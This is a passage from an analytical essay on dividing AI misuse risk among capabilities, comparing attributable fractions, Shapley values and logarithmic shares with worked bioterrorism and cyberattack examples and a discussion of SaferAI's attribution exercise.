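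A total above the true joint share doesn't always indicate an interaction, though. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. A standard formula gives attributable fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54.2%, although the two exposures together account for 44.4% of cases. The sum is too high because the formula treats everyone without one exposure as having the baseline risk, even if they have the other. Using each group's actual risk gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which sum to 44.4%.

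A factor's estimated share of the risk also depends on how the factor is defined. Levine notes that if being over 15 counted as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction could be 100%. By the same reasoning, the ability to produce text would account for almost all of nearly any risk from a language model, because removing it would disable most of the model's other capabilities. This would be true, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a safeguard.

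### Making the parts sum to the whole

One solution is to report the interaction separately. *A Tutorial on Interaction* divides the joint effect of two factors into the effect of each factor alone and their interaction. Its example is a study that recorded smoking and a genetic variant in 1,836 lung cancer patients and 1,452 controls. The variant alone accounted for 0.8% of the joint effect, smoking alone for 51.4%, and the interaction for 47.8%.

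Removing the variant from people with both factors would therefore eliminate 48.6% of the joint effect, even though the variant had almost no effect alone. Removing smoking would eliminate 99.2%. Reporting all three parts shows this, which a single figure of 1% or 49% for the variant would not.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* takes a related approach based on Rothman's sufficient causes. It calculates a weight for each class of causes, and the weights sum to 100%.

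Some people want a single number for each factor. The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of cooperative games, provides one by averaging over the orders in which the factors could arrive. With two factors there are only two orders. If A arrives first, it adds a. If B arrives first, it adds b, and A then adds the rest of the rise, D − b. The average of a and D − b is

A's Shapley value = (D + a − b) / 2

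B's value is (D + b − a) / 2, so the two values always sum to D. Each factor gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction. In the lung cancer study, the variant would get 24.7% of the joint effect and smoking 75.3%.

The formula requires the difference between a and b, which can't be calculated from the baseline and combined rates. Laboratory coaching's Shapley value could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.85 points. If someone measured coaching's separate effect and found it to be 0.15 points, its Shapley value would be between 0.075 points (if b is 0.85) and 0.5 points (if b is 0).

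It is tempting to split the rise equally when nothing is known about a and b. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three rules that together allow only the Shapley value:

- Two factors that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal credit.
- A factor that never adds anything gets no credit.
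- If an outcome is the sum of two others, a factor's credit for it is the sum of its credits for those two.

The first rule applies to factors with equal effects. The effects here are unknown, so an equal split of 0.425 points each is a convention that doesn't measure each factor's contribution.

Even when all four cells are known, the Shapley value may not be the right number for a decision. With two factors, it equals the expected effect of adding one when the other has a 50% chance of already being present. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that attackers can already get planning help from another model. With equal multipliers, releasing laboratory coaching would then add 0.237 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.575 points on average, compared with a Shapley value of 0.425. A developer deciding whether to release the coaching should use the 0.575 figure.

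### Four ways to assign credit

Suppose laboratory coaching doubles the risk, planning help multiplies it by 3.33, and the effects multiply. The risk is then 0.15% with neither, 0.30% with coaching, 0.50% with planning help and 1.0% with both. "First in" means the rise in risk from adding a capability to the baseline, and "last in" means the rise from adding it when the other is already present. The logarithmic method compares the logarithms of the two multipliers. Its shares also sum to 100%, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

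| Method | Coaching | Planning help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in | 18% | 41% | 59% |
| Last in | 59% | 82% | 141% |
| Shapley value | 38% | 62% | 100% |
| Logarithmic | 37% | 63% | 100% |

First-in credit is the right measure for predicting the effect of one capability alone, while last-in credit is better for deciding which capability to remove once both are present. The Shapley and logarithmic shares are compromises, and neither predicts what would happen if a developer blocked a capability.

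If the effects were additive instead, with coaching contributing 0.15 points and planning help 0.70, the first three methods would all give coaching 18% and planning help 82%. The logarithmic method, averaged over both orders, would give 23% and 77%, because it measures proportional rather than absolute increases. The last two rows of the table therefore won't always match as closely as they do in this example.

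With more factors, the number of possible orders grows quickly. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, studied ten risk factors for stroke, which can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. They sampled 10,000 of these orders at random. For each order, they calculated how much removing each factor would reduce strokes once the factors before it had been removed, then averaged the results. Together, the ten factors accounted for 88.6% of strokes. High blood pressure had the largest average share (23.0%), followed by physical inactivity (19.5%).

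These shares depend on assumptions about how the factors influence each other. When Ferguson and colleagues ignored the effects of inactivity on other risk factors, such as blood pressure, inactivity's share fell to 16.5%, but the total didn't change. Likewise, an AI capability that improves other capabilities would have a larger share if the analyst counted those improvements.

Analysts who know the order of the factors can use it instead of averaging over possible orders. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, divide the total according to a fixed sequence of factors. For AI, this method could describe how much the risk rose as each capability appeared. However, it can make the newest capability look far more dangerous than the others.

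Righetti's three-capability scenario has this problem. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000 with both forms of coaching, and then to about 50,000 with virus discovery, so adding virus discovery last accounts for 36,000 deaths a year. If the effects multiply, adding the same capability first would account for only about 5,100 (2,000 × 50,000 / 14,000, minus the original 2,000), about a seventh as many.

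Treating the two forms of coaching as a single factor gives the following division of the 48,000 additional deaths:

| Method | Both forms of coaching | Virus discovery |
|---|---|---|
| First in | 12,000 (25%) | 5,100 (11%) |
| Last in | 42,900 (89%) | 36,000 (75%) |
| Shapley value | 27,400 (57%) | 20,600 (43%) |
| Logarithmic share | 60% | 40% |

### SaferAI's attribution exercise

Murray and colleagues used logarithmic Shapley values to compare the four factors in each of their cyberattack models: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. They could calculate the risk for any combination of factors from each model's formula, so they had no missing cells.

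Let B be a factor's average value at baseline and U its average value with AI. Because the models multiply the factors, changing one from B to U always adds log(U / B) to the logarithm of the total risk, whichever factors have already changed. Every order gives the same answer, so there is no need to average. Murray and colleagues then convert the results to percentages:

share = 100 × log(U / B) / (sum of the absolute values of log(U / B) for all factors)

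Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, leaves attempts unchanged, triples the chance of success and reduces the damage per success by 10%. The shares are 37%, 0%, 58% and −6%. Their absolute values sum to 100%, apart from rounding.

Murray and colleagues use this method because Shapley values assign equal credit to equal contributions and account for the whole change, and because taking logarithms suits a model that multiplies its factors. They also say that the method is simple to calculate and avoids cases where necessary factors get too little credit because other factors share it.

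The last reason is only partly convincing. Logarithmic shares still sum to 100%, so two capabilities with equal multipliers get 50% each, even though in the bioterrorism example removing either would eliminate 72% of the added risk. The method makes the credit independent of order, but it doesn't show how much harm a safeguard would prevent.

No single factor was the main driver across the nine models. The same factor could be very important in one scenario and negligible or negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts attributed this partly to the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. The factors' shares were less extreme for AI that could solve every benchmark task than for the AI of the time.

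Some shares were negative in the models of data breaches, denial-of-service attacks, state espionage and criminals who sell access to hacked networks. For espionage with the AI available at the time, all four factors fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' narrow ranges, as they did for the falls in expected losses.

They also divided the change in the chance of success among the steps of an attack. Five of the 14 categories of attacker activity, including gaining initial access and moving through a network, had the most influence. Initial access was among the most important steps in many models but had a negative share in others.

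Converting to percentages also discards the size of the change, so the percentages are only useful alongside the total rise in risk. If AI raised two factors by 1% each, both would get 50%, the same as if it raised each tenfold. If one factor doubled and another halved, the shares would be 50% and −50%, even though the total risk hadn't changed.

### Objections to Shapley values

Most criticism of Shapley values comes from machine learning, where researchers use them to divide a model's prediction among its inputs, known as features. Kumar and colleagues object that the division depends on what counts as a separate feature. In their example, a model has two features, A and B, and adding an exact copy of B changes A's credit even though the predictions stay the same. This happens because A came before B in half of the orders, but comes before both B and its copy in only a third of them.

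Splitting a factor can have a similar effect. In the three-capability scenario, virus discovery has a Shapley value of 20,600 deaths, or 43% of the additional deaths, when the two forms of coaching count as one factor. If they count as two, with equal multipliers, this falls to 18,300 deaths, or 38%, even though nothing about virus discovery has changed. Its logarithmic share is 40% in both cases, which is an advantage of that method when the effects multiply.

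Analysts can reduce this problem by defining the factors before calculating anything and separating only those that someone could restrict independently. The choice of factors is then less arbitrary, but two reasonable analysts could still choose differently and get different shares.

Another objection is that a Shapley value can depend heavily on guesses about combinations of factors that don't occur in reality, because calculating it requires the outcome for every combination. A system that coaches laboratory work brilliantly but can't plan might be one such combination. Kumar and colleagues explain that the alternative is to use conditional estimates, which account for factors that tend to occur together. But these can attribute part of the outcome to a factor that has no effect of its own, as conditional forecasts of AI risk can.

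*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes how methods that all use Shapley values can disagree because they define a feature's absence differently. An AI risk assessor must also choose a definition. "No planning help" could mean that the model refuses such requests, that it lacks the ability, or that no model available to attackers has the ability.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and non-zero for one that is irrelevant. A feature is relevant here, roughly, if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), shows that such misleading results occur for arbitrarily many yes-or-no functions.

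A factor's Shapley value can be misleadingly zero when its positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose a capability lowers a cyber risk from 1% to 0.5% by itself, because defenders use it to fix flaws, but raises the risk from 1% to 1.5% when attackers also have a second capability. Its Shapley value is zero, even though it changes the risk in both situations. This can't happen with two factors that never lower the risk, because a Shapley value of zero then means the factor adds nothing whether it comes first or second. The objection is therefore less serious for capabilities that only help attackers than for those that also help defenders.

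A more basic objection is that dividing responsibility makes no sense when causes act together. Levine cites a 1978 paper by the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued that we can learn nothing from such divisions about causal processes or the realistic effects of an intervention. If a deposit box needs two keys, neither key causes a particular percentage of the opening. Levine adds that even a removal share means little unless someone can specify an intervention that would remove the factor without changing anything else.

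This objection is convincing if the purpose is to explain or prevent a harm. It is weaker when people have to divide a fixed total, such as the compensation owed by two companies whose products jointly caused the damage. The Shapley value at least has explicit rules that the companies could accept or reject in advance. Kumar and colleagues also describe a version that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This version can use what is known about the causes, but they consider its sensitivity to that knowledge a significant limitation.

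### Working from two rates in practice

An analyst with only a baseline and a combined rate should describe how the harm happens before calculating anything, so that a convenient answer doesn't influence the description. The description should include whether the two capabilities help with different required steps or substitute for each other.

The analyst can then calculate bounds on the interaction. In the bioterrorism example, it is between −0.85 and +0.85 points if neither capability lowers the risk. Ruling out substitution might justify a range of 0 to 0.85, and assuming the effects multiply narrows it to between 0 and 0.38. Reporting all three ranges shows how much each assumption narrows the estimate.

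Calculating a proposed safeguard's effect under rival assumptions is usually more informative than calculating each capability's share. Blocking planning help would lower the combined risk by 0.85 points if neither capability raises the risk alone, by 0.61 if each multiplies it by the same factor, by 0.425 if each adds the same amount, and by nothing if either alone produces the full increase. If a reduction of 0.425 points would justify the safeguard, only the last assumption, or something close to it, would change the decision.

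If the decision does depend on the assumption, the analyst needs to measure one of the two missing cells. Measuring either one would halve the range for the interaction, from 1.7 points wide to 0.85. An extreme result would also rule out one direction for the interaction, which couldn't be negative if coaching alone added nothing, or positive if it added the full 0.85 points.

Measuring one missing cell often reduces uncertainty about the interaction more than measuring the other. If very few people can do the laboratory work unaided, planning help alone can't add much, perhaps 0 to 0.1 points, while coaching alone might add anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Measuring the effect of coaching alone would therefore leave the interaction uncertain by only 0.1 points, compared with 0.6 if planning help alone were measured instead.

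The coaching-only cell is also the one to measure when deciding whether to block planning help. The benefit of blocking it is p11 − p10, the combined risk minus the risk with coaching alone, so the calculation doesn't require the baseline or the effect of planning help alone. A developer can measure the coaching-only risk by testing a model that can coach but not plan. If testing all four cells is too expensive, the developer could test only this cell and the combined one, or ask forecasters for the missing estimate.
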